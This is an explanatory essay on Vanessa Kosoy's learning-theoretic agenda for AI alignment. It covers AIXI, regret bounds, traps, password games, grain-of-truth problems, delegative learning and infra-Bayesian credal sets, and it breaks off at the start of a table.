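# The learning-theoretic agenda as a complete route to AI alignment

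## What the learning-theoretic agenda is and what it claims

The learning-theoretic agenda (LTA) is a research program in AI alignment, the field that tries to make artificial agents pursue the goals their users actually have. Vanessa Kosoy, who started and leads the program, wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents, precise enough that a researcher could write down an AI design and prove, under stated assumptions, that it is aligned. The name comes from learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much data and computation a learner needs to perform well. According to Shallow Review, a survey of technical AI safety research, the theory has to cover humans as well as the AIs we want. The AI Kosoy has in mind must work out a person's goals, so it needs an account of what it means for a person to have goals.

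One reason to approach alignment mathematically is that the vagueness of terms like "goals" and "understanding" lets anyone join the discussion but also makes the questions intractable, as Petillo remarked in *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy* (2023). Kosoy compares the approach to cryptography. A proof that a protocol is secure will not stop someone from choosing a birthday as a password, but it reduces the question of security to a list of assumptions that people can check one by one. She adds that we cannot learn from experiments alone how their results carry over to new domains, scales and architectures. A theory also gives a vocabulary to people who never calculate with it, much as knowing what heat, work and entropy are helps an engineer reason about engines.

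### From the 2018 statement to the present

Kosoy came to alignment from software engineering. When she appeared on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, she had worked in software for over fifteen years and in alignment for about five, and was a research associate at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. She had set out her program in a 2018 essay, *The Learning-Theoretic AI Alignment Research Agenda*, which won the $7,500 first prize in a contest funded by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The judges, Mowshowitz and Slepnev, most liked that she gave reasons for working on her problems that were concrete enough for others to disagree with.

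The 2018 essay, which contained no new theorems, divided the work into four parts: a theory of reinforcement learning (learning by acting and receiving rewards) general enough to serve as a definition of intelligence; protocols by which an AI could learn human values; defenses against "daemons", hostile agents that an AI might simulate while reasoning; and, at low priority, an analysis of recursive self-improvement. In much of the value learning, the AI would rely on a human adviser and hand over control whenever it could not tell whether an action was safe. Kosoy also sketched "incomplete models", hypotheses that describe the world only in part.

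That sketch grew into infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses cannot capture the whole world. According to the LessWrong topic page *Infra-Bayesianism*, Kosoy and Alex Appel began publishing the theory in August 2020 and followed it in November 2021 with an article on infra-Bayesian physicalism, which extends it to hypotheses about the physical universe. The introductory sequence *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes the theory as having developed out of the agenda, but many readers came to mistake it for the whole agenda.

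Kosoy (2023) restated the program in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, partly to correct that impression. She organized it around five problems and eighteen numbered research directions, and replaced the human adviser with a new protocol, Physicalist Superimitation (PSI). The research organization ALTER offered $50,000 for the best substantial contribution submitted before October 2023. Work since then includes papers on infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory and on ambiguous online learning, which Kosoy announced in April and June 2025. She is now research lead at CORAL and director of AI research at ALTER, and is writing a doctorate on the same research at the Technion. In a later note on the 2023 statement, she still called it the best overview of the agenda.

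### The model of an ideal agent

The mathematics begins with an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent chooses an action, the environment returns an observation, and the record of all actions and observations so far is the history. A policy π is a rule that gives the agent's next action for every history. An environment μ is a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation for every history and action. Together, π and μ determine the probability of every course the interaction could take. A utility function U gives each course a number that measures how good it is; in reinforcement learning this is usually a sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. The expected utility E[U | π, μ] is the average of U weighted by those probabilities.

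If the agent knew μ, acting well would be a matter of calculation. Since it does not, it starts from a prior ζ, which assigns a weight to each environment on a list of candidates (the hypotheses), and it shifts the weights by Bayes's rule as observations come in. A policy is Bayes-optimal for the prior if it maximizes

Σ ζ(μ) · E[U | π, μ],

where the sum runs over all the hypotheses. Almost everything then depends on the choice of prior.

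Occam's razor suggests preferring simple hypotheses. Simplicity can be defined exactly relative to a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an object x is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x on that machine. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very small K, while the record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a K close to a million. (Switching to another universal machine changes K by at most a constant that doesn't depend on x.) The Solomonoff prior gives a hypothesis of complexity K a weight of roughly 2^(−K), so each additional bit halves the weight. For example, a world that obeys one law forever is simpler than a world that obeys the same law only until a particular day, because the program for the second must also contain the date. If the date takes ten bits, the first world starts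 out about a thousand times more probable.

Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the Solomonoff prior over all computable environments. Kosoy starts from AIXI because it formalizes each part of the ordinary notion of an intelligent agent, a system that builds sophisticated models of the world and uses them to plan toward goals. Building models corresponds to Bayes's rule, their sophistication to the Solomonoff prior, and planning to the maximization of expected utility. Her *Learning-theoretic agenda reading list* refers newcomers to Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* or his 2000 paper for the details.

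Kosoy keeps expected utility despite common objections that its axioms are doubtful, or that humans behave irrationally and have no utility function. She regards the theorems that derive expected utility from a few axioms as evidence for it, not proof, and gives more weight to what others have built with it, such as control theory and game theory. She thinks a useful critic would offer a better alternative, or a concrete problem that nobody can solve without one.

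### Five problems with AIXI

With the other ingredients she finds plenty of fault, and these faults organize the program.

1. Computational limits: no computer can run AIXI, and the priors for which computers can come close to optimal behavior in reasonable time are too poor to describe the real world.
2. Frequentist guarantees: AIXI does best on average over all its hypotheses, which does not ensure that it does well in the one universe it inhabits, so Kosoy looks for bounds on regret, the reward a learner loses compared with the best policy for the true environment.
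3. Value ontology: AIXI's utility function depends only on what AIXI observes, whereas people care about things they never observe, such as how many people suffer from malaria.
4. Cartesian privilege: AIXI's measure of simplicity applies to descriptions of the agent's own actions and observations, while physicists look for simplicity in the equations for particles and fields.
5. Descriptive agent theory: AIXI is a definition of the ideal agent for a given utility function, and provides no means of recognizing real, imperfect agents or of inferring what they want.

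Kosoy's 2018 list of AIXI's flaws included neither value ontology nor descriptive agent theory. The agenda added them along with the change of protocol. An AI that relies on an adviser can make some progress by watching which actions the adviser considers safe. But an AI that must find its user in the physical world and serve that user's goals needs a criterion for what counts as an agent, and a language for describing goals that does not depend on anyone's sensors.

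### Why any gap in the theory of agency might matter

People often ask what one of these problems has to do with alignment. Kosoy sometimes has a specific answer, but she also has a general one. If nobody understands some aspect of intelligent agency, then any AI that somebody designs either lacks that aspect and is probably too weak to protect humanity, or has it without the designers understanding why or how, and is probably misaligned. By this argument, every fundamental question about agency bears on alignment, even if nobody can identify a particular disaster that would follow from leaving it open.

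The dilemma assumes that protection has to come from an AI that is itself an agent. Few would deny that an AI that models the world and plans toward the wrong goals is dangerous. It is less obvious that the remedy must be another planner with the right goals, rather than less ambitious machines, laws, or restraint. Kosoy answers that such an agent is the sort of solution she envisions. This explains why she studies agents, but it doesn't show that other solutions would fail.

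If the remedy is an agent, one that lacks some aspect of agency might be too weak to protect humanity. The usual objection is that such an AI could still help people build a better one. A participant in the discussion under Byrnes (2021), *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, argued that researchers who had AIs with "good alignment" could use them to make AIs with better alignment. One reviewer of the 2023 statement likewise considered safety work in the setting of AIXI overrated compared with agendas that rely on automated research. Another reviewer asked who was thinking about what the automated researchers should do, and suggested that they might solve Kosoy's problems. This keeps her problems relevant, but it means accepting that the weaker AI is useful for something. Kosoy holds that nobody can be very confident which approaches are promising until there is a theory of agents,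 and she would presumably say the same of automating the research.

The other horn, that an AI with an aspect its designers do not understand is probably misaligned, is more contestable. Kosoy argues in a parenthesis that alignment is a small target, and that significant phenomena the designers failed to account for are likely to make them miss. But designers might have good evidence about an AI's goals without understanding everything else about it, such as how it forms its concepts of solid objects. Kosoy's distrust of purely empirical evidence partly answers this objection, because good behavior in tests may not last once the system grows more capable or meets new circumstances. That is a reason not to rule out misalignment, but to call it probable, one would have to know how closely the unexplained aspect is tied to the system's goals, and this surely differs from one aspect to another.

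Finally, the dilemma is of practical use only if a mathematical theory of intelligence exists and applies to the AIs that people build. In a comment on the 2018 essay, a reader objected that the human brain looks like a collection of tricks that evolution found by trial and error. Kosoy replied that if intelligence were a collection of unrelated tricks, selection in a prehistoric environment should have produced creatures good at prehistoric problems and little else, whereas humans have landed on the moon. The rejoinder was that intelligence could instead be a large collection of fairly general innovations, like the features of the human body, which can do many things without having a simple core. Kosoy thought that the body does have a simple core (a spine, jointed limbs, fingers) and that the rest serves efficiency. The exchange settled little. In the essay itself, she was more confident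 that intelligence has a mathematical theory than that a strong AI could rest on simple principles.

Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, had a different worry. Kosoy tends to treat agents as more or less Bayesian, which Byrnes considers a problematic assumption about future AI because many learning algorithms do not look Bayesian. Kosoy replied in the comments with a stronger claim than he had expected. She claimed that any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm must, in the limit, do nearly as well as if it had known the true environment, on average over some natural prior. She includes the algorithms that train deep neural networks, though she grants that nobody yet knows how to describe the right prior for them. Until somebody does, the claim may well be true, but engineers may not be able to use it to learn anything about a particular system.

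### The completeness claim

An argument that makes every fundamental question relevant gives no way to tell when the questions will run out. Kosoy allows for this by including in her plan whatever further problems "will crystallize in the process". When a skeptic later doubted that anyone could complete the theory of agents, she explained that she meant complete in the way that information theory or computational complexity theory is complete. Key conjectures in complexity theory remain unproven, but researchers know what they are talking about and can apply the theory. She added that "create" would have been a better word than "complete".

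She says the agenda has "an end-to-end proposal for solving alignment", called PSI, which is "still fairly speculative" and, for now, informal. PSI starts from the theory of agents and ends with an AI that pursues its user's goals. She uses it to demonstrate one way the theory might yield a full solution, but it is not her main motivation. She considers the case for a mathematical theory of agents much more robust than the case for PSI, and expects the theory to help analyze rival protocols too, such as debate, in which AIs argue against each other before a human judge. She is "fairly optimistic" that the agenda leads to a full solution, but finds it much harder to say whether it will come in time, and thinks most of the work is still to be done.

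Kosoy claims that for each stage between a theory of agency and an aligned AI, she can name a component and say, at least informally, what it should do, and that nothing found so far casts doubt on the whole. She does not claim that every component already exists as mathematics, with its theorems proved, or that each delivers its result in the form the next one requires. The phrase "end-to-end" could suggest both if read without its qualification. Her four-step plan for an implementation starts with finding fairly good solutions to the five problems.

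In order, the components are these. (ADAM, the Algorithmic Descriptive Agency Measure, is a proposed score of how well a simple goal explains a policy.)

| Component | What goes in | What should come out |
|---|---|---|
| Regret bounds | A class of environments and a learner | A limit on the reward lost through ignorance |
| Infra-Bayesian learning theory | Hypotheses that describe the world only in part | Similar limits where the world is more complex than the learner |
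| Infra-Bayesian physicalism | Hypotheses about the physical world and the results of computations | The computations that the universe runs |
| ADAM | A policy | The degree to which it is an agent, and its likely goal |
| PSI | The agents present under each hypothesis | The user, the user's goals, and a policy that pursues them |
| Alignment guarantee | PSI, with assumptions about the user and the prior | A proof that the AI serves the user's goals by the user's lights |
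| Implementation | The guarantee and a feasible algorithm | A working AI |

The table separates the components more cleanly than the research does. Computational limits affect every row, because the last row can't use a component that no computer can run or approximate. Kosoy also warns that some of her research directions currently have little connection, and that if they succeed, somebody will still have to merge them into one theory. One example is the step from infra-Bayesian physicalism to ADAM. Kosoy defined ADAM for agents that have AIXI's privileged standpoint, but PSI is meant to apply it to computations in a universe where no agent has one. In 2023 she had not decided whether PSI should model its user as an agent with that standpoint or without it.

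## Regret bounds and why they fail for general agents

An AI that has to find out what its user wants starts in ignorance, and a proof that it will serve the user needs a limit on what that ignorance can cost. Learning theorists measure the cost as regret. Let U_T be the sum of the rewards over the first T steps, with each reward between 0 and 1. The regret of a policy π in an environment μ is

Reg(π, μ, T) = max_π′ E[U_T | π′, μ] − E[U_T | π, μ].

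The first term is the average reward of the best policy that someone who knew μ could write down, and the second is what π earns on average. For an agent with a prior ζ, the Bayesian regret weights the regret in each hypothesis by its probability:

BReg(π, ζ, T) = Σ ζ(μ) · Reg(π, μ, T).

A regret bound is a theorem that limits an agent's regret in every environment of some class. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019), an agent learns an environment if its regret is sublinear, meaning that it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T. For example, a bound of 10√T allows a total loss of 1,000 after 10,000 steps, an average of 0.1 per step. After a million steps it allows 10,000, an average of 0.01. If the regret were 0.1 · T instead, the agent would keep losing an average of 0.1 per step however long it practiced.

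*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines learning by behavior. An agent has learned a fact when it acts optimally given that fact, whether or not anyone can find a stored belief inside it. A regret bound also shows how fast the agent learns. This matters for alignment because an AI that needed ten thousand years of observation to learn its user's values would be no help to that user.

### Why a good average is not enough

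The first term of the regret does not depend on the agent's policy, so a policy minimizes Bayesian regret exactly when it maximizes expected utility, as AIXI does. But the minimum Bayesian regret may still be large, and it may come almost entirely from a few environments.

*An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) gives an example that goes back to Hutter. In one environment, an agent that first goes left enters heaven forever, and one that first goes right enters hell forever. In the other environment, the directions are reversed. Suppose the reward is 1 per step in heaven and 0 in hell, and the prior gives the first environment a probability of 0.4 and the second 0.6. The Bayes-optimal agent goes right because this gives the highest expected total reward, 0.6 · T over T steps. If it is in the first environment, it enters hell and never gets any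 reward.

The same introduction proves that if any family of policies can learn a countable class of environments, then the Bayes-optimal policies learn it too, for every prior that gives each environment positive weight. This is because an agent's regret in one environment can't exceed its Bayesian regret divided by that environment's weight. In an environment with a weight of one in a thousand, the loss can be a thousand times the average, but if the average loss per step shrinks to zero, so does the loss per step in that environment. Whether an agent like AIXI satisfies a regret bound therefore depends on its hypothesis class, and AIXI's class of all computable environments is far too large for such a bound.

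### Traps

The heaven and hell example shows the difficulty, whatever the prior. Any policy goes left at the first step with some probability p.

1. In the environment where left is right (so to speak), the policy earns p · T on average. The best policy earns T, so the regret is (1 − p) · T.
2. In the opposite environment, the policy earns (1 − p) · T, and the regret is p · T.
3. The two regrets add up to T. At least one of them is therefore T/2 or more.

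Choosing the first action by a fair coin flip gives an expected regret of T/2 in both environments, and any other probability gives more in one of them. Hell is a trap because nothing the agent does after the first step has any effect. No class that contains both environments, as AIXI's does, admits a sublinear regret bound.

Kosoy explains that theorists usually avoid the problem in one of two ways. Some assume that the environment has no traps. Others divide time into episodes and either reset the world after each one or compare the agent only with what it could still have achieved given its earlier mistakes. Either way, a trap causes no further regret once the agent has fallen into it. Algorithms that satisfy such bounds for sufficiently general environments explore at random and eventually enter every trap they come across. This might be acceptable for a program that learns a board game,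 but not for one that controls a spacecraft or performs surgery.

Traps are also common wherever there are other agents, because other agents remember. If an AI insults somebody, it can apologize, but it can't return to the state before the insult. Aiming for Bayes-optimality instead of low regret is also difficult, because with traps even approximating the Bayes-optimal policy is NP-hard. No efficient algorithm can do it in general if P ≠ NP, as is widely believed. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* notes that this holds even for a handful of deterministic environments.

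### Password games

Suppose we simply rule out traps. The regret should then depend on how much there is to learn, for which a natural measure is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity K. It should also depend on the diameter D, the longest time that an agent needs, on average, to get from one state to another by the best route. (As D goes to infinity, a trap develops.) One would hope for a bound of the form

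Reg ≤ C · K^a · D^b · T^c, with c < 1.

Kosoy has a simple counterexample to this hope, though the hope has some support from work on bandits, which are repeated choices among a fixed set of options. Russo and Van Roy showed that regret in bandits grows with the square root of the entropy of the prior, another measure of how much there is to learn.

An agent enters a password at a terminal, one binary digit per step. After n digits, the terminal accepts the password if it is correct and otherwise clears the screen. Once the terminal accepts the password, the agent receives a reward of 1 per step for as long as it leaves the terminal alone. It can also restart the game, so no action is irreversible. The reward in all other states is 0, and a wrong attempt does not reveal which digits were wrong.

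For n = 30, there are 2^30, or about 1.07 billion, possible passwords, and the agent can do no better than try them one by one. If the password is random, the agent needs about 537 million attempts on average. At 30 steps per attempt, that is about 16 billion steps, compared with 30 for an agent that knew the password.

Suppose T is those 16 billion steps. Half of the passwords are still untried at the end, and if the correct one is among them, the agent's regret is nearly T. If it is in the other half, the regret is T/2 on average. The regret averaged over all passwords is therefore about three quarters of T, or 12 billion, and it must be at least that high for at least one password.

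Yet K and D are small. Describing the game takes a fixed number of bits for the rules and 30 bits for the password, and the agent can get from any state to any other in about 60 steps. If K and D were both 60, a bound of K · D · √T would allow a regret of 457 million, less than a twentieth of the true figure. Larger constants or higher powers would make the bound hold at n = 30, but it would still fail at larger n. Each additional digit more than doubles the length of the search, while adding only one bit to K and two steps to D. At the matching T, the regret grows exponentially in n, as fast as T itself, so it eventually exceeds the bound for any fixed a, b and c < 1.

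The agent eventually learns the password, so the problem is how long it takes. Kosoy attributes this problem, like the problem of traps, to how theorists define guarantees rather than to the agent, since no agent could find a random password faster. Theorists can exclude the difficult cases by assumption. Ronca and De Giacomo, who study a class of environments in which password games arise with few states, assume that an agent acting at random would have a good chance of reaching every state. A random typist finds a 30-bit password about once in a billion attempts, so this assumption excludes the game, but it also excludes any real task that takes a long sequence of correct steps.

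### When the true environment is not on the list

So far we have assumed that the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses. Under this assumption, a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins ensures that a Bayesian agent's predictions come to match what happens, at least along the course of action it follows. The assumption cannot hold for an agent in the real world, because the agent must be able to compute with its hypotheses, and the world, which contains the agent's own hardware and much else, is more complex than anything the agent can compute.

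When an agent's assumptions are wrong, how badly it predicts depends on the environment. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (2025) describes an agent that watches a coin and assumes independent flips with an unknown bias. After h heads in n flips, it assigns the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the coin alternates between heads and tails, the agent's estimate settles at one half. It misses the pattern, but no fixed bias would fit better. If the flips instead come in blocks of one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on, the agent does much worse. After the four heads, it has seen five heads in seven flips and gives the next head a probability of two thirds, just before eight tails in a row. It stops favoring heads about a third of the way through that block, and by the end it is nearly as confident of tails as it had been of heads, just before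 sixteen heads. As the blocks grow, it favors the wrong side for longer each time.

Pathak, who has written papers on learning theory, doubted in a discussion of these examples that a simple learner must fail when the hypotheses are complex. In Pathak's example, an unknown rule assigns a number to every network of points. The number is either the size of the largest group of points that are all connected to each other, or the size of the largest group in which no two are connected. Both are very hard to compute. But the learner can identify the rule by asking for the number of a network in which all n points are connected, which is n under the first rule and 1 under the second. Someone replied that the example was valid but that such cases are contrived. It seems to me a stronger objection that the learner has identified the rule but can't use it. If its reward depended on predicting the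 numbers of other networks, its regret could stay high, and by Kosoy's definition it would have learned very little.

The usual answer to nonrealizability is agnostic learning, which compares the agent with the best hypothesis it has. For a class H and a distance d between environments, the bound would look like

Reg(π, μ, T) ≤ f(T) + C · T · min_{ν ∈ H} d(μ, ν),

where f is sublinear. The second term is the permanent price of a bad model. If C times the distance is 0.05, the agent may lose a twentieth of a reward at every step forever. Zanette and colleagues proved a result of this kind for reinforcement learning, although they measure the error in the agent's estimates of long-term reward rather than in its model of the environment. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* raises the objection that a Bayes-optimal agent need not satisfy an agnostic bound, as far as Kosoy can tell, so the link between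 Bayesian and guaranteed performance breaks. The bound is also only as good as the nearest hypothesis. For a small agent in a complicated world, the second term may be so large that the bound allows any behavior whatever.

A preference for simplicity may help on its own. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showed that a version of Solomonoff's method learns to predict the computable part of a sequence even if the rest is uncomputable. For example, if every second digit is 0 and the others follow no program, it learns to predict the zeros. Their result covers only the prediction of deterministic patterns, and Kosoy lists the extension to agents that act as an open problem. Her main answer is to use credal sets as hypotheses. A credal set is a set of probability distributions that leaves unspecified whatever the agent can't model.

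### Two agents that model each other

Other agents make it especially hard for an agent's list of hypotheses to include the true one. Suppose Alice and Bob play matching pennies, in which each shows one side of a coin, and Alice wins if the sides match and Bob wins if they differ. Alice's hypotheses are programs that Bob might be running. To choose well, she runs them and responds to what they do. Bob does the same with his hypotheses about her. If Bob's actual program is on Alice's list, then Alice simulates Bob, who simulates Alice, and so on, and neither ever makes a move. If Alice excludes programs that take too long, she moves in time, but she also excludes Bob's actual program, because it does as much computation as hers.

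Kalai and Lehrer posed this in 1993 as the grain-of-truth problem, which is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best response to any mixture of its members. Small classes are easy to find. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies that cooperate until some date, then defect forever after that date or after either player defects. A player who expects the opponent to use one of these strategies does best by using one too, so both players' beliefs can be true. But this class contains very few kinds of strategy and works for a single known game.

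A reflective oracle permits a much larger class. It is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it, such as whether a given program will output "heads" with probability greater than p. It answers truthfully if the probability is above or below p, and may answer at random if the probability is exactly p, which prevents paradox. For example, a program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting heads is above one half, and then do the opposite of what the answer predicts. Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs heads exactly half the time, so the random answer is allowed. Alice can therefore ask the oracle about Bob without simulating him, which avoids the regress.

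Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used reflective oracles to attack the problem in 2016. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues repaired and extended their proofs in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). The resulting class contains every computable strategy and Bayes-optimal responses. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable priors over this class converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy. Players also converge in unknown games if they use Thompson sampling, which means picking a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting on it for a while. Some reflective oracles are limit-computable, meaning that a program can approximate them ever more closely but cannot determine how close it is.

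However, there are many reflective oracles, and the players must all use the same one. Kosoy objects that someone would in effect have to coordinate the design of all the agents in advance. Wyeth and colleagues agree that assuming a shared oracle is hard to justify, but suggest that it might be reasonable for members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. An AI can't count on sharing an oracle with a stranger's AI, let alone with its user. For unknown games, the theorem also compares each player only with the best it could still do from its present position, so, like the episodic bounds, it doesn't count losses from traps the player has already fallen into. Nor does it establish how long convergence takes in these games.

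### Repairs for traps

Kosoy proved in 2019 that an agent can achieve sublinear regret despite traps if it can delegate single decisions to an adviser. The adviser must never enter a trap and must have at least a small probability of choosing the best action, but can otherwise choose badly. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it still considers, and delegates the decision if not.

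If T is the number of steps that the agent effectively plans for, the regret grows at most like T^(3/4) and the number of delegations at most like T^(1/4). For T = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, each multiplied by a constant. The constants grow roughly as N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With a million hypotheses, the regret bound is weaker than the trivial bound T until T reaches about 10^36, ignoring other factors. The result shows that advice can overcome traps in principle, for a finite list of small environments. It does not transfer directly to PSI, which has no adviser.

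The expanding safety envelope replaces the adviser with a few actions that the agent knows to be safe at the start. Exploring these may let it gradually discover other safe actions. A robot that may only use one corridor, for example, might see from there that the next room has a solid floor. The benchmark is then the best policy that uses only actions whose safety the agent can discover in this way. This is much fairer than the clairvoyant benchmark, but it guarantees nothing in the heaven and hell example, where no first step is known to be safe. With a rich prior, the agent can also establish safety only approximately, because the prior will always include some hypothesis under which the floor could collapse. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy suggests a guarantee that takes effect once the agent's beliefs come close to a simpler prior under which it can discover safe actions. She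 proposes this as a research direction and offers no theorem.

Metacognitive agents address the computational side of the problem. Besides acting in the world, such an agent can run programs through an internal interface and observe their outputs. It forms beliefs about computations just as it forms beliefs about the weather. Running a program that simulates a jump off a cliff is usually reversible, unlike the jump itself, so the agent can learn about computations by trial and error. It can then use what it has learned to plan in the external world, and come closer to the Bayes-optimal policy than it could by direct calculation. The agent can even consider the hypothesis that the world is a sample from the Solomonoff prior. This hypothesis is easy to state, and the only difficulty is working out its consequences, which are facts about computations.

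The proposal resembles logical induction, a method by Garrabrant and colleagues for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Kosoy also wants guarantees about reward and not only belief, useful rates of convergence, and an agent that chooses for itself which programs to run. She points to existing theorems on automata, which are simple machines with finitely many states. An algorithm can identify an unknown automaton if it can run the automaton on inputs of its choice and receives a counterexample whenever its guess is wrong. The number of queries it needs is polynomial in the automaton's size. Nobody has yet turned this into a theorem about planning. Kosoy has also stated a more exact criterion for what such an agent should learn, which includes a place for a regret bound, but she has not given a proof that any algorithm meets it.

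Even if metacognition succeeded completely, the agent couldn't tell which of the two environments it was in, because knowing every mathematical fact wouldn't reveal whether heaven is on the left. It could only make the best bet its prior allows. Metacognition would therefore make Bayes-optimal behavior feasible without restoring a guarantee for the one universe we have. A few programs also have dangerous side effects, for instance if they exploit a flaw in the hardware.

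### Treating the password as noise

Kosoy proposes changing what counts as regret in password games. Suppose we merge a prior into a single environment that draws one of the hypotheses at random and then behaves accordingly. The agent's best policy and expected reward stay the same, but its Bayesian regret drops to zero because there is now only one hypothesis, which the agent already knows. Bayesian regret therefore depends on which part of our ignorance we describe as uncertainty between hypotheses (epistemic) and which part as chance within a hypothesis (aleatoric). If we count the password as chance, the agent is compared with someone who knows the rules of the game but not the password, and it does just as well as they do.

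Used without restraint, this would excuse anything. We could count the location of heaven as chance too, and traps would disappear from the theory while remaining in the world. An epistemic regret bound needs a principled way to decide what is noise. Kosoy takes one from algorithmic statistics. Describe an object x as the output of a program p on an input q, and require the description to be nearly as short as possible:

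|p| + |q| ≤ K(x) + δ,

where |p| and |q| are lengths in bits, p halts on every input, and δ is a small allowance. The length S of the shortest such p is the sophistication of x. It measures the structure in x, and the remaining K − S bits are incompressible noise. In the password game, p contains the rules and q the password. As n grows, S stays about the same and K − S grows with n.

A regret bound could then treat S and K − S separately. If regret is measured against someone who knows the password, the bound would have to grow exponentially with K − S, since random digits can only be found by guessing, but it could remain polynomial in S. If the password were the first thirty binary digits of π, a short program would generate it, and an agent that prefers simple hypotheses should try it long before trying a billion alternatives. Kosoy has written down the form such a bound might take and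 calls it something one can hope for, but she has not proved it and leaves open how large δ should be.

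## Infra-Bayesian beliefs and worst-case decisions

Credal sets allow an agent's hypotheses to be vague. Suppose an urn contains 100 balls, each red or black, and at most 25 are red. A Bayesian has to choose a single probability of drawing red, even without any reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.2, while an infra-Bayesian can keep the whole range from 0 to 0.25. The distributions in this range form a credal set, which is closed (it includes the endpoints) and convex (it includes every mixture of its members). Convexity makes sense because someone who considers two distributions possible, and has no opinion about which is likelier, can't rule out a mixture of them. Economists call this ignorance Knightian uncertainty, after Frank Knight, who distinguished it from measurable risk in 1921.

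A gamble is then worth its expected payoff under the least favorable distribution in the set. A ticket that pays $1 if the ball is black is worth 75 cents, because the probability of black is at least 0.75. A ticket that pays $1 if the ball is red is worth nothing, because there may be no red balls. But the two tickets together always pay $1, so the pair is worth 25 cents more than the total of their separate values. With a single probability distribution, the pair would always be worth exactly that total.

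Much of this is older than infra-Bayesianism. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) cites Levi and Walley for the notion of a credal set, and Walley (1991) for the generalized Bayes rule, which updates a credal set. In 1989, Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences. Kosoy and Appel worked out some of the same ideas independently before they found this literature. Kosoy describes their contribution as combining imprecise probability with reinforcement learning, which adds sequences of decisions and regret bounds, and applying the result to puzzles such as Newcomb's problem. Appel also counts a new update rule among the innovations.

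### Laws and Murphy

An agent needs beliefs about what would follow from each of its policies. An infra-Bayesian law Λ assigns to every policy π a credal set Λ(π) of distributions over histories. One could also represent a hypothesis as a set of environments, but then different sets may amount to the same hypothesis. Suppose every action leads to outcome A in one environment and to outcome B in another. Adding a third environment, in which action 0 leads to A and action 1 to B, doesn't change the law, because either action could already lead to either outcome.

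The value of a policy under a law is

V(π, Λ) = min_{P ∈ Λ(π)} E_P[U],

and the agent chooses the policy with the highest value. Kosoy and Appel call the imagined adversary who picks the worst P Murphy. Murphy moves second, after seeing the whole policy. Appel warns readers not to think of Murphy as a being with plans and resources, because the name only stands for the minimum in the formula.

An agent that considers several laws gives each a weight ζ(Λ) and maximizes

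Σ ζ(Λ) · V(π, Λ).

It therefore averages over its hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and assumes the worst only within each one. If every credal set contains a single distribution, this is the Bayes-optimal rule.

### A half-predictable sequence

Suppose an agent watches a sequence of 100 bits. Each even-numbered bit is 1 with probability 0.8, whatever came before it. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, including the output of a program written to defeat the agent and too complex for the agent to run. The credal set contains every distribution that gives the even-numbered bits their known probability. Before each bit, the agent may bet $1 on its value at even odds, or pass.

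A bet on 1 at an even position gains 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 dollars on average under every distribution in the set, so Murphy can't affect it. At the odd positions, the set includes a sequence that makes every one of the agent's bets lose. If the agent bets on all the bits, its worst-case expectation is 50 · 0.6 − 50 = −20 dollars. If it bets on 1 at the even positions and passes at the odd ones, it can expect $30, which is the best it can do. (Tossing a coin to choose the odd bets does not help unless the law also guarantees that the coin is fair and that nothing else can read it. The theory treats an agent's source of randomness as part of the environment.)

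The agent makes no prediction about the odd bits, yet it can count on an average of $30 in any environment that fits the law, however complicated. A law can also connect the two kinds of bits. If each even bit repeated the odd bit before it, the agent still couldn't predict the odd bits, but it would win all fifty bets on the even ones.

A Bayesian needs probabilities for the odd bits as well, and betting on them can lose money. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* illustrates this with Bob, a Bayesian who knows of two yes-or-no questions and gives each answer a probability of one half. Omega, who is very good at predicting both the answers and Bob, chooses which question to ask. Bob may bet on the answer, winning $1.10 if he is right and losing $1 if he is wrong. He expects to gain 5 cents per bet. But if the answers are independent, he is right about both questions only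 a quarter of the time, and otherwise Omega can ask one that he gets wrong. He therefore averages 0.25 · 1.10 − 0.75 · 1 = −0.475 dollars per bet.

Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that leaves Omega's choice of question open. Every way of betting has a negative worst-case expectation, so she declines. Bob could avoid the loss by believing that his bets influence the answers, but this would be an odd belief.

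### Updating without changing plans

An agent that chose its whole policy at the start would never need to update its beliefs. In practice, it is easier to decide as one goes along, and those decisions should agree with the best plan made at the start. This agreement is called dynamic consistency. Updating a credal set in the obvious way, by conditioning each distribution in it separately, loses dynamic consistency. Walley's rule does essentially this.

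*Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020), by Diffractor (Appel's pseudonym) and Vanessa (Kosoy), gives an example in which an agent sees a fair coin land and then says "heads" or "tails". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which of two environments it is in. In COPY, it gets 1 for matching the coin and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, if the coin lands heads, it gets 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads"; if the coin lands tails, it gets 0.5 whatever it says.

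| Policy | COPY | REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
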